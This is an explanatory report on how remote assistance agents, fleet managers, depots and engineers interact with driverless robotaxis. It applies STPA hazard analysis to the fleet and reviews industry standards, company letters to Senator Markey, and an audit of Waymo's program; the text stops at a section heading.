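# Remote Assistance and Fleet Operations in Robotaxi Safety

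## Who runs a driverless taxi fleet, and how they act on the vehicles

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The onboard hardware and software that drive it are together called the automated driving system (ADS). The ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road from moment to moment.

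People still act on the vehicle, but they do it from elsewhere. Remote staff answer questions about a blocked street. A crew drives out to fetch a car that cannot continue. Cleaners and mechanics at a depot return it to service, and engineers change the software that every car in the fleet runs.

Two companies supply most of the evidence about this work. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities until October 2023, when California suspended the company's driverless permits after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

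Waymo is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and operates in 15 US cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

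An ADS that drives well may still act on a wrong answer from a person, and a person may give the right answer too late. Testing the ADS or the person alone will miss such failures. The question for the rest of this report is therefore what shows that the vehicle and its human support are safe as one system.

### Advising a vehicle and driving it

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, that person performs part or all of the dynamic driving task. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, distinguish the two by whether the person sends high-level guidance or direct speed and steering commands. A remote driver therefore has to watch the road continuously, as a driver in the seat would.

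Much of the public record on company practice comes from seven letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who asked about remote operations in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff at Aurora, a driverless trucking company, can only advise the automated driving system (ADS), and that the ADS acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely. Motional, May Mobility, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe much the same arrangement.

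Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its agents may take direct control of a car as a last resort, once it is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Each company has its own job title for these workers, but this report calls them all "remote assistance agents". The report covers the dispute over where advice ends and control begins in its discussion of standards and laws.

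### Before the rider gets in

When someone in San Francisco orders a Waymo, the first people to affect the trip are engineers who did their work weeks earlier. They wrote the software, prepared the maps, and tested the release before it went to the cars. Waymo told Markey that its testing in every release cycle confirms that the ADS refuses unsafe path suggestions from remote agents.

Engineers can affect more vehicles than anyone else in the company, because a software fault can be present in every car, while an agent's mistake usually affects only one. When Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026, the company filed a recall, the formal notice to the US regulator of a safety defect and its remedy. According to Popa, the recall covered 3,871 vehicles, which is close to the whole fleet.

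The cars come from depots. According to Waymo's letter, depot staff include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, and service specialists who prepare vehicles for passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker describes the work as messier than these job titles suggest.

A person or program then has to send the car to the rider. Wolf and colleagues call the person in charge of this the fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles, sets routes and schedules, sends cars to charge, and passes driving problems to a remote operator. Software does most of the scheduling. Wolf and colleagues separate the fleet manager's job from the remote operator's, citing Dix and colleagues, who argue that one person cannot build a detailed understanding of a single car's situation while overseeing a fleet. In a small fleet, one person might still do both jobs. Wolf and colleagues drew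 these roles from research literature because companies publish little about their control rooms, so their scheme describes the functions that someone must perform, not how Waymo or any other company organizes its staff.

### One session, step by step

In Waymo's public explainer *Fleet response* (2024), which the company still cited to Markey two years later, a car comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS sends a request for help. A session is the exchange between the vehicle and the agent, from that request until its close.

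What triggers a request varies by company. Waymo's letter describes requests in ambiguous situations even when the ADS could confidently proceed alone. A Motional car typically makes a safe stop or slows to a very low speed, then sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan. A request from a Motional car is more likely to mean that the car is waiting for a person, so comparing the two companies by their number of requests could mislead.

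A Waymo car's request goes into a common pool, and software matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. No agent has been watching the car before then. Tesla also assigns connections through software, and its agents cannot connect to a car at will.

The agent then sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of the surroundings as the ADS has interpreted them. Waymo also lets agents rewind the video, which helps when the important event happened just before the request. All of this information comes from the vehicle's own sensors, so a parked van that blocks the cameras also blocks the agent's view. The agent uses it to form a picture of the scene, which hazard analysts call a process model, and bases the answer on that picture.

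The answer can take several forms:

- **A yes or a no.** Motional's agents can approve the plan that the vehicle has put forward, and May Mobility's can approve a driving choice outside the car's pre-approved behavior.
- **A label.** The agent states which lane the cones close, or identifies an object that the software could not classify. Waymo's simplest requests are checks on whether a car is occupied or clean.
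- **A path.** The agent tells the car to use a certain lane, or draws a route for it to consider. In one of Waymo's examples a car had to make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street, and the agent's guidance took it onto a private driveway, which the ADS would not normally use.

The ADS evaluates an agent's answer before acting on it, and every company that limits its agents to advice relies heavily on this check. The check probably protects better against bad paths than against wrong labels. Software can compare a proposed path with the obstacles its sensors detect and refuse the path if they overlap. A label is harder to verify because the ADS requested it to fill a gap in its own information. If an agent wrongly reports that the left lane is open, the ADS may have little evidence against the answer until the car is closer.

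While the request is open, the ADS continues the dynamic driving task with the information it has, and it may slow, stop or find its own way through. Waymo reports that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The ADS can also wait before following an answer. In a video that Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it, then backs up to create space once the road clears. The agent proposes that it merge again, and it does. Waymo selected that clip, so it shows that the ADS's check on suggestions can work, but not how often it fails.

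With the car past the cones, the session closes and the agent returns to the pool.

### Latency and response time

Two delays affect a session. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. Response time runs from the vehicle's request to the arrival of an answer, so it also includes waiting, reading and deciding.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad, and compares the connection to the blink of an eye. Waymo's letter to Markey gives only an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. The calculation below shows how both statements can be true. Its latencies are Waymo's medians, and the other values are invented for illustration.

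| Step | Agent in the US (seconds) | Agent abroad (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Request travels to the agent | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Request waits for a free agent | 2 | 2 |
| Agent watches and rewinds the video | 5 | 5 |
| Agent decides and enters an answer | 3 | 3 |
| Answer travels back | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Response time** | **10.3** | **10.5** |

The network accounts for at most half a second of the response time, and moving the agent to another continent adds a fifth of a second. If every agent is busy and the wait grows from 2 seconds to 30, the response time with an agent abroad rises to 38.5 seconds, but the latency does not change.

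A car at 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second. It moves less than 3 metres during a signal delay of 250 milliseconds, but would move about 117 metres in the full 10.5 seconds if it did not slow down. An agent cannot prevent an imminent collision on that timescale, and Waymo states that it did not design the requests for that purpose. Latency matters much more for a remote driver, because each steering correction depends on a fresh image and a prompt command. Waymo gives this as a reason for not using remote driving.

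### When advice is not enough

If a remote agent's answer does not help or the connection fails, the ADS should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue. Aurora requires that its truck's safety not suffer if no agent replies, for whatever reason. Interiano gives pulling off the freeway as an example of what the ADS would do. Waymo and Zoox also describe cars that can pull over without help.

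The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. Tesla justifies its low-speed remote driving as a way to move a car promptly out of a bad position. Waymo has built a tool for a similar case, in which a car is stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

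If our car is in a collision, Waymo's Event Response Team takes over the case. Its senior agents, all based in the United States, speak with the rider and the police, arrange towing and collect data for the reports that regulators require. Waymo designed the collision alert to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and the ADS to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Police officers and firefighters may reach the car before any employee does. Waymo publishes instructions for them and has trained more than 35,000 of them in person.

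When a car cannot resume driving by itself, someone has to go to it. Waymo sends its Roadside Assistance crew to retrieve the vehicle manually, and Motional sends field staff. Wolf and colleagues call this person the field operator, who drives the car until the automation can take over again, or removes it if it is defective. Field crews are the only people described here who routinely perform the dynamic driving task themselves.

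### Acting on the whole fleet

Managers can also change how many cars are on the road, and where. Zoox tracks in real time how busy its agents are. When demand for their help is high, it can call in more agents or move sessions to another center. It can also reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders, so the supply of agents can limit the size of the service.

A manager can stop one kind of driving and leave the rest running, which an agent answering questions one car at a time cannot do. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Popa reported that Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere and kept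 its cars on surface streets. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

After our rider gets out, the car drives on empty to its next passenger, a charger or the depot. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, according to state data examined in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). With nobody in the cabin to report a problem, the company depends on the vehicle's own signals and on people nearby.

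The record of the session may also go back to the engineers. Motional uses path plans that its agents have reviewed as training data for the ADS. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changes and avoidance. Agents now mostly handle other kinds of questions, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear whether its cars need less help overall.

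## Hazard analysis: the fleet drawn as a control structure

Hazard analysis means finding out, before an accident, how a system could do harm. In traditional methods, an engineer lists the system's parts, considers how each could fail, and may combine the probabilities of those failures into a figure for the whole system. In a robotaxi fleet, this approach works well for failures such as a dead camera or a lost phone connection, but it is weaker when a working camera, a trained agent and software that meets its specification together put a car in the wrong place.

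### Accidents without a broken part

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered a different explanation of why accidents happen. In her model, called STAMP, safety depends on keeping a system's behavior within limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. An accident happens when the people, rules and machines that should enforce a limit do not enforce it well enough. A broken part can cause this, but so can parts that each work as designed and combine badly.

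*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device and the ferries both worked, but a car parked on a moving ferry is moving with its engine off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board. Nobody could drive them off in port, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

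Analyzing a system part by part assumes that each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole, and that no feedback loops connect the parts. Remote assistance is a feedback loop, because the agent's answer changes what the car does, which changes what the agent sees next.

In Leveson's model, a controller is any person, organization or program that gives commands to something and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. That picture may be wrong from the start because of poor training or faulty software, or it may become wrong later because feedback is missing, late or incorrect.

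*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed. That also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was climbing.

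Everyone at the plant also believed that the heating liquid could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. A software update to a robotaxi fleet carries a similar risk, because agents and managers may keep relying on facts that were true only of the previous version.

### The steps of STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard-analysis method that Leveson built on this model. The analyst does the following:

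1. List the losses to prevent. A loss is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as injury, damage or failure of the service.
2. List the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are as bad as they can be. Heavy rain is not a hazard in this sense, because nobody at the company controls it, but a car standing in deep water is. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint: cars must stay out of deep water.
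3. Draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.
4. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller may fail to give a command, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or apply it too long.
5. Write causal scenarios. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might have no effect.

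Leveson and Thomas stress that an arrow in the diagram means only that one controller can send commands to another, not that the receiver will obey. Sometimes the receiver is right to refuse. This definition suits remote assistance, where the ADS may reject an agent's suggestion.

STPA is also a worst-case analysis, so the analyst must keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, the ADS checks the paths that agents suggest, but the analyst must still work out what happens when an agent suggests a bad path and the check misses it.

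### The control structure of a robotaxi fleet

The table below lists the people and systems in a typical fleet, from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. It combines company disclosures with ordinary assumptions about how such a business runs, and does not reproduce any company's own diagram.

| Controller and what it controls | Control action | Feedback | Process model it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
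| Regulator, over the company | Grants, limits or suspends permits; seeks recalls | Crash reports, company data, inspections, complaints | How safely the whole operation runs, including its remote staff |
| Company management, over all departments | Sets budgets, staffing and launch dates | Incident reports, audits, workload figures | Whether staff and software can support the present service |
| Release engineering, over the ADS in every car | Deploys or withdraws software and maps | Test results, driving logs, session records | How the release behaves on the streets where cars now drive |
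| Fleet management, over cars in service | Dispatches cars, closes areas, suspends service | Car locations, weather warnings, number of waiting requests | Which streets are passable and how many agents are free |
| Remote assistance agent, over the ADS in one car | Confirms, labels or suggests a path | Video, drawing of the scene, the ADS's question | What surrounds the car, and what the ADS will do with the answer |
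| Depot, over a car between trips | Repairs, releases or holds the car | Inspections, diagnostic data, fault reports | The condition of the car and its sensors |
| ADS, over the vehicle's hardware | Steers, brakes, accelerates | Sensor readings, wheel speeds | Where the car is, what is near it, and whether the road is drivable |

An analyst can use the state diagram by Wolf and colleagues to fill in the remote assistance row in more detail. The diagram shows the actions a remote operator can take to resolve a stoppage and the vehicle states that connect them. The analyst can strike out any action that the law or the company forbids and examine the rest.

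Drawing the structure exposes some weak points. For example, the fleet manager and the agent can both send commands to the same car. Leveson and Thomas note that controllers working in parallel can act quickly, but each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. During a flood, a manager might close a street while an agent approves a car's path along it, so the company needs a rule about which command takes priority.

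Release engineering needs particular attention because published analyses usually leave it out. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two modeled the development process as well as the operation of the finished product. Yet the training data or training process may cause a wrong output, and an analyst who studies only the car in service may miss that cause. Qi and colleagues therefore propose adding control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation to the diagram.

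### A flooded street, worked through

The following case is invented. In heavy rain, a driverless car with one passenger reaches a dip in the road under a railway bridge. Water covers the road, and the ADS cannot estimate its depth. The car stops, and the ADS sends a request for permission to proceed. The company's limit for driving through water is 15 centimetres.

The losses to prevent are injury to people and damage to the car. The first hazard is a car in water deeper than 15 centimetres. The second is a car stopped where traffic may hit it or where it blocks an emergency vehicle. Keeping a car stopped can cause the second hazard, so the agent cannot treat "do not proceed" as safe in every case.

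The ADS's request is feedback, not a command, under Leveson and Thomas's definitions, because being able to trigger a response does not amount to control. They add that confusing the two usually makes little difference, since a later step covers missing and late feedback. The next table therefore treats the request the same way as the commands.

| Decision | Not given | Given in the wrong situation | Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
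|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tells the car to proceed | The water is 5 cm deep and the car stays in the path of an ambulance | The water is 40 cm deep | The answer comes after a minute, when the water has risen past the limit | The approval stays valid while the car waits and the water rises |
| ADS asks for help | The ADS takes the water for wet asphalt and drives in | The ADS asks about every puddle, and cars stand in traffic waiting for answers | The ADS asks once its front wheels are in deep water | The ADS cancels the request when a truck drives through, and follows it |
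| Manager suspends service in the area | Cars keep arriving at the bridge | The order makes cars halt at once, some of them in the water | The order comes after several cars have entered the water | The manager reopens the area when the rain stops, before the water drains |
| Depot releases a car | No car is available to collect a passenger from an exposed stop | Water has damaged the car's brakes | The car leaves before a mechanic has finished the inspection | The release stays valid after the car drives through deep water again |
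| Engineers deploy an update for detecting water | Cars keep software that misses standing water | The new software takes wet asphalt for a flood and stops cars in fast traffic | Cars receive the update before agents learn that the question has changed | The rollout stops halfway, and agents deal with two versions without knowing it |

The last column applies only to commands that have a duration, such as an approval that remains valid until the car has crossed the water. It does not apply to a "proceed" that the ADS acts on at once. A Waymo agent's wrong answer about a school bus was a command given in the wrong situation.

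Each decision yields a safety constraint:

- An agent may approve the crossing only when current evidence puts the water below the limit, and must answer in time or send the car elsewhere. The approval must lapse if the car waits or the water rises.
- The ADS must stop short of water whose depth it cannot establish, in a place where the car can safely wait. It must keep the request open until it has an answer or has turned away, and must handle shallow puddles without help.
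- The fleet manager must close a low street at the first credible report of flooding and direct cars nearby to safe places. The street stays closed until someone confirms that the water has gone.
- The depot may release a car only after a completed inspection, and must do so promptly when the car is sound and a passenger needs it. Any drive through deep water cancels the release.
- Engineers must test the update on flooded streets and on merely wet ones, and brief agents before deploying it where cars need it. During a rollout, agents must be able to see which version a car is running.

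The last step is to explain how the unsafe commands could arise. Suppose the agent approves the crossing when the water is 40 centimetres deep. The video shows a flat, dark surface with no sign of its depth. The agent rewinds it and sees another car pass safely, but the water has risen since then. The three-dimensional drawing shows an open lane, because the software in this example does not draw water as an obstacle. The agent concludes from all this that the water is shallow.

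The question on the agent's screen, whether the lane is clear, adds to the problem. The agent answers yes, meaning that no object blocks the lane, but the software treats that answer as permission to drive through. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that remote guidance needs a formal definition so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity.

The ADS then checks the path for obstacles, finds none and drives into the water. A list of component failures would not include this accident, because the camera and network functioned, the agent followed the procedure, and the software met its specification. STPA leads the analyst to the missing feedback about depth and to a possible remedy, which is to add a "depth unknown" answer that makes the car find another route.

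A correct answer can also have no effect. The agent may reply "do not proceed" just as the car loses its connection under the bridge. If the ADS resumes after a fixed wait, the car enters the water. The company must therefore decide what the ADS does when no answer arrives. Aurora, for example, requires its trucks to stay safe without a reply.

### Published analyses that include remote operators

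In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) carried out a similar exercise on a much larger scale. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves within set conditions and can reach a safe stop without human help. The University of California team modeled a fleet operator that had bought 100 to 300 of these cars from a separate developer and ran them day and night from several depots.

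The model has three main decision-makers: the ADS-equipped vehicle, a fleet operations center and a maintenance center. In the operations center, "safety operators" watch the vehicles and send commands, and "service operators" talk to passengers and emergency services, but neither group drives the vehicles remotely.

Ma and colleagues divided the work into five phases: maintenance and updates, driving without passengers, driving with passengers, pick-up and drop-off, and the aftermath of an incident. They then combined four methods:

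- Event sequence diagrams traced how a trip could unfold. Four diagrams held more than 100 events and led to 41 outcomes.
- Task analysis broke the work of people and software into more than 200 tasks.
- Fault trees traced 13 selected events back to more than 120 possible contributing events.
- STPA mapped 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback.

The team identified 43 hazards with 912 failure modes, or specific ways a hazard could arise. It selected 20 hazard scenarios relevant to remote operations and rated the risk of each from 1 to 5.

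| Phase | Scenarios | Highest risk rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without passengers | 7 | 5 for five scenarios, 3 for two | The operations center does not notice that a car needs to stop safely, or sends it the wrong command |
| Driving with passengers | 6 | 5 for five scenarios, 4 for one | The center makes the same errors, or fails to communicate with a passenger |
| After an incident | 7 | 4 for all seven | The center does not contact first responders, or does not confirm whether other road users are involved |

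The operations center fails in 14 of the 20 scenarios, the ADS in five and the maintenance center in one. The project ended in June 2023, four months before the Cruise crash.

The failure modes show how one person's error can depend on another's. A safety operator may not realize that a car needs to stop because the car has not reported a fault, or because a service operator in the same room heard a passenger ask for an emergency stop and did not pass on the request.

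The ratings combine estimates of frequency, severity and how easily someone could control the situation. Ma and colleagues chose to overestimate risk where they were unsure, and did not examine how a car's speed affects the harm from a crash. Ten of the 20 scenarios received the top rating, so the ratings do little to help a manager choose among those ten.

The team also listed 63 measures related to remote operations and prioritized them by multiplying a rank for safety impact, where 1 is the greatest, by scores from 1 to 3 for cost, time and frequency of effort. A lower product meant a higher priority. A measure with the greatest safety impact but the highest effort scores would get 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which falls in the lowest priority class. The team therefore added a rule that gives any measure with a high safety impact top priority, regardless of effort.

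That rule kept well-designed screens and alarms for operators among the top priorities despite their cost. Suitable shift lengths, good working conditions and procedures for sharing information ranked highly even without the rule. Ma and colleagues also suggest that a fleet operator keep its cars out of areas with unreliable wireless coverage, even where the developer allows them to drive.

These results apply only partly to Waymo, because Ma and colleagues' model assumes that safety operators monitor the cars continuously and can step in when the ADS has missed a problem. Waymo's agents join only on request. If the ADS mistakes deep water for wet asphalt, it sends no request, so the human backup assumed in the model is largely absent.

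Ma and colleagues left inspection and maintenance out of the ranking, although they traced some failures of remote supervision to poor maintenance. Correa-Jullian, Ramos, Mosleh and Ma covered the depot in separate work, including a 2024 STPA of fleet maintenance.

A German analysis by Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle but stopped at the point where the remote operator came in. They looked for conditions that can cause dangerous behavior without any malfunction, such as a low sun that blinds a camera. They examined one hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian, and found 14 unsafe control actions.

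Two of the 14 involved human error in teleoperation, here meaning remote driving. Graubohm and colleagues call teleoperation an important source of hazardous behavior but set those two aside as needing a separate analysis. The other 12 produced 103 causal scenarios, of which 55 were relevant to their question. These scenarios all concern the automated vehicle and do not explain the remote operator's errors.

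### Limits of the method, and its defenders' replies

The claim that STPA finds more causes than older methods comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison it had found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many others. But Leveson now writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many published ones used simple systems or inexperienced STPA teams.

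The comparison she rates most highly took place at a fertilizer plant. An expert team used HAZOP, an established method in which engineers consider deviations from intended conditions, such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, found the flaw with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

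HAZOP had also given too little attention to missing feedback, interactions between controllers, and operators' wrong assumptions about automation. The flooded street involves all three. The result is good evidence that STPA can find such problems, but it comes from one plant and cannot show how reliably STPA would find them in a fleet of thousands of cars.

STPA produces no probabilities. It can show that a late answer is dangerous at a flooded street, but not how often answers will be late or how many agents a company should employ. Its defenders regard this as a strength. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, so failure probabilities for them have no sound basis. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that it would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks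 in 2013.

The argument is convincing for a design flaw such as the ambiguous question about the lane, which can cause the same error whenever the situation recurs. It is less convincing for a remote assistance center as a whole, because waiting times vary with demand and a company that keeps session records can count how many answers were late or wrong. Staffing decisions require those figures as well as the control structure.

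The quality of an STPA also depends on the people who do it. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, used STPA on an experimental car that coordinates with other vehicles by radio. The analysis helped them find and correct design flaws early. But they described searching for causes by brainstorming until nobody could think of any more, so the completeness of the search depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

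Reporting many hazards or scenarios does not show that a company's analysis was thorough, because the counts depend partly on what analysts classify as a hazard. Oscarsson and colleagues derived 98 unsafe control actions from seven hazards. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) lists 176 hazards for an automated car at the supplier Continental, but only 27 unsafe control actions. The two studies covered different systems, but they also differed in what they counted as a hazard. One of the 176 is a loss of steering control caused by a wrong torque value. Leveson and Thomas would class that value as a cause, and they advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

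Defenders of STPA dispute the charge that it is brainstorming. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this helps only with commands that appear in the diagram. If the analyst forgets the depot, no one will examine its decision to release a car. Graubohm and colleagues reply that STPA directs the search toward the causes of specific unsafe commands, and so relies less on individual experience than open brainstorming does. They accept that an analyst who overlooks one kind of vehicle behavior can miss every scenario that follows from it, and they leave open how to check that an analysis is thorough.

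Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, meant to let reviewers find gaps. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues more modestly that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system but can prevent whole classes of accidents. For example, a rule that cars never enter water of unknown depth would protect against many scenarios nobody had written down, provided the ADS recognizes the water.

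Secrecy is the largest obstacle for outsiders. They can draw the links in a fleet and derive questions from them, but only the company can say how its agents judge the depth of water, when a manager must close a street, or whether agents can see which software version a car runs. Ma and colleagues built their model from standards, research and companies' voluntary safety reports, so it describes a plausible fleet rather than one in service. They also doubt whether an operator that buys its cars would know enough about the developer's software.

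Leveson and Thomas reply that an analysis can begin with an incomplete control structure and will help reveal missing feedback, which designers can then add. But an outsider who finds a gap cannot tell whether it is in the company's controls or only in the public record.

A regulator can demand the missing procedures, but having them on file is not enough. Before the Moerdijk explosion, Dutch inspectors checked each year that companies had the right documents and made a few spot checks to see whether staff followed them. According to Leveson, the inspectors did not notice, or did not react, when Shell departed from its own safety management system.

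## Standards, audits and laws: whether remote advice counts as control

In Leveson and Thomas's terms, a remote assistance agent is a controller because the agent can send commands to the car. Industry standards and most laws use a narrower test based on whether the agent performs the dynamic driving task. The result can determine whether agents need a driver's license, which country they may work from, and who is responsible for a crash that follows a wrong reply.

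### The companies' case

The test comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as the car stays within set conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such conditions.

J3016 defines both remote driving and remote assistance. Its definition of remote driving includes taking over from a distance when the automation cannot continue. Remote assistance exists only at Levels 4 and 5, according to *Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021), because the ADS must perform the whole driving task. In one of J3016's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs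 the car to proceed, and the ADS then does the driving.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop automated vehicles, turned these definitions into a guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). It describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control, and divides a session into the car's data collection, the "trigger" for a request, and the agent's response. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives the guideline's example of roadworks where temporary lines lead onto the shoulder. The car is not normally allowed to drive there, so an agent confirms that it can follow the lines. The same article calls remote assistance "non-safety critical" because agents have no duty to notice a danger and step in.

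In their letters to Senator Markey, the companies apply this reasoning to their own fleets. May Mobility's agents have no access to the systems that govern speed, braking and steering, and the ADS can reject, adjust or delay whatever they suggest. Zoox adds that if an agent works from old video, the robotaxi will not follow guidance that conflicts with what is in front of it. Interiano compares Aurora's agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow a flight for its whole duration, while its own agents handle one question and return to the pool.

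The strongest argument that remote advice is not control is that control belongs to whatever decides, at each instant, whether the car moves. A driver who phones a friend to ask whether a bridge is open is still the driver. Remote advice also has a practical advantage over remote driving, because losing the connection does not leave a moving car without a driver.

### What each company lets its agents do

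The table summarizes the seven letters.

| Company | What agents may do | Direct control of the vehicle's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve or replace the car's plan; direct it to move or stop at an emergency scene | None |
| Nuro | Give limited input in a set format | None |
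| Tesla | Advise; change the path or destination; nudge the car forward or back; lock doors; restart systems | As a last resort, taken up at 2 mph or less and capped at 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A 2 mph tool for leaving a high-speed lane, unused outside training as of February 2026 |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | None |

Direct control, Tesla's last resort, is remote driving under J3016's definition, and Tesla does not claim otherwise. According to Tesla's letter, the ADS must grant access, and the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts a command. One passage in the letter allows an agent to take control at up to 2 mph, while another requires the car to be stationary. Tesla lists the short forward or reverse "nudge" among its ordinary commands, separately from direct control.

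Waymo's tool is harder to classify. The agent decides when the car creeps forward, and the tool limits how it moves. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it is unclear from the letter whether the ADS could stop the car partway if a pedestrian stepped in front of it. If it could, the command resembles an unusually specific path suggestion. Otherwise, the agent would be doing part of the driving, if only for a few metres.

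Some remote work fits neither of J3016's categories. Zoox writes that its staff monitor the fleet but take no part in a vehicle's decisions until the vehicle requests help. Susanna Gallun, interviewed by Junko Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, points out that J3016 has no separate term for a remote monitor or supervisor. Someone who watches a fleet and is free to act on what they see has a different job from someone who responds only when a vehicle requests help, even if neither drives the vehicle.

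### The audit of Waymo's program

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance program in 2025 against the 2023 AVSC guideline and found that Waymo adhered to it. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days on site watching operations. The audit also covered cybersecurity and examined whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, according to Waymo's letter to Markey.

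This is better evidence than a company's description of itself, because outsiders watched the work. It supports the claim that Waymo trains its agents and confines them to advice, at least at the time and place of the visit. The letter mentions a visit to only one of Waymo's four facilities.

The guideline limits what the audit could establish. It offers definitions, a general process, examples of triggers and suggestions for training, so a company can follow it and still have agents who answer too slowly or are wrong too often. Waymo's account doesn't give error rates, response times or how often the ADS caught a bad suggestion. The industry also wrote the guideline, and Interiano states that Aurora "led the charge" to create its definitions.

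TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case program, examining how the company makes and checks its safety claims. A safety case is the argument and evidence that the cars are safe without a driver. Based on Waymo's descriptions, neither audit measured how well the cars and the agents perform together.

The consortium has since added a second guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers agents' training, qualification and assessment, and the human factors that affect their performance. It appeared in August 2026, nine months after Waymo announced its audit result, so the audit could not have tested the program against it.

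### Koopman's six roles

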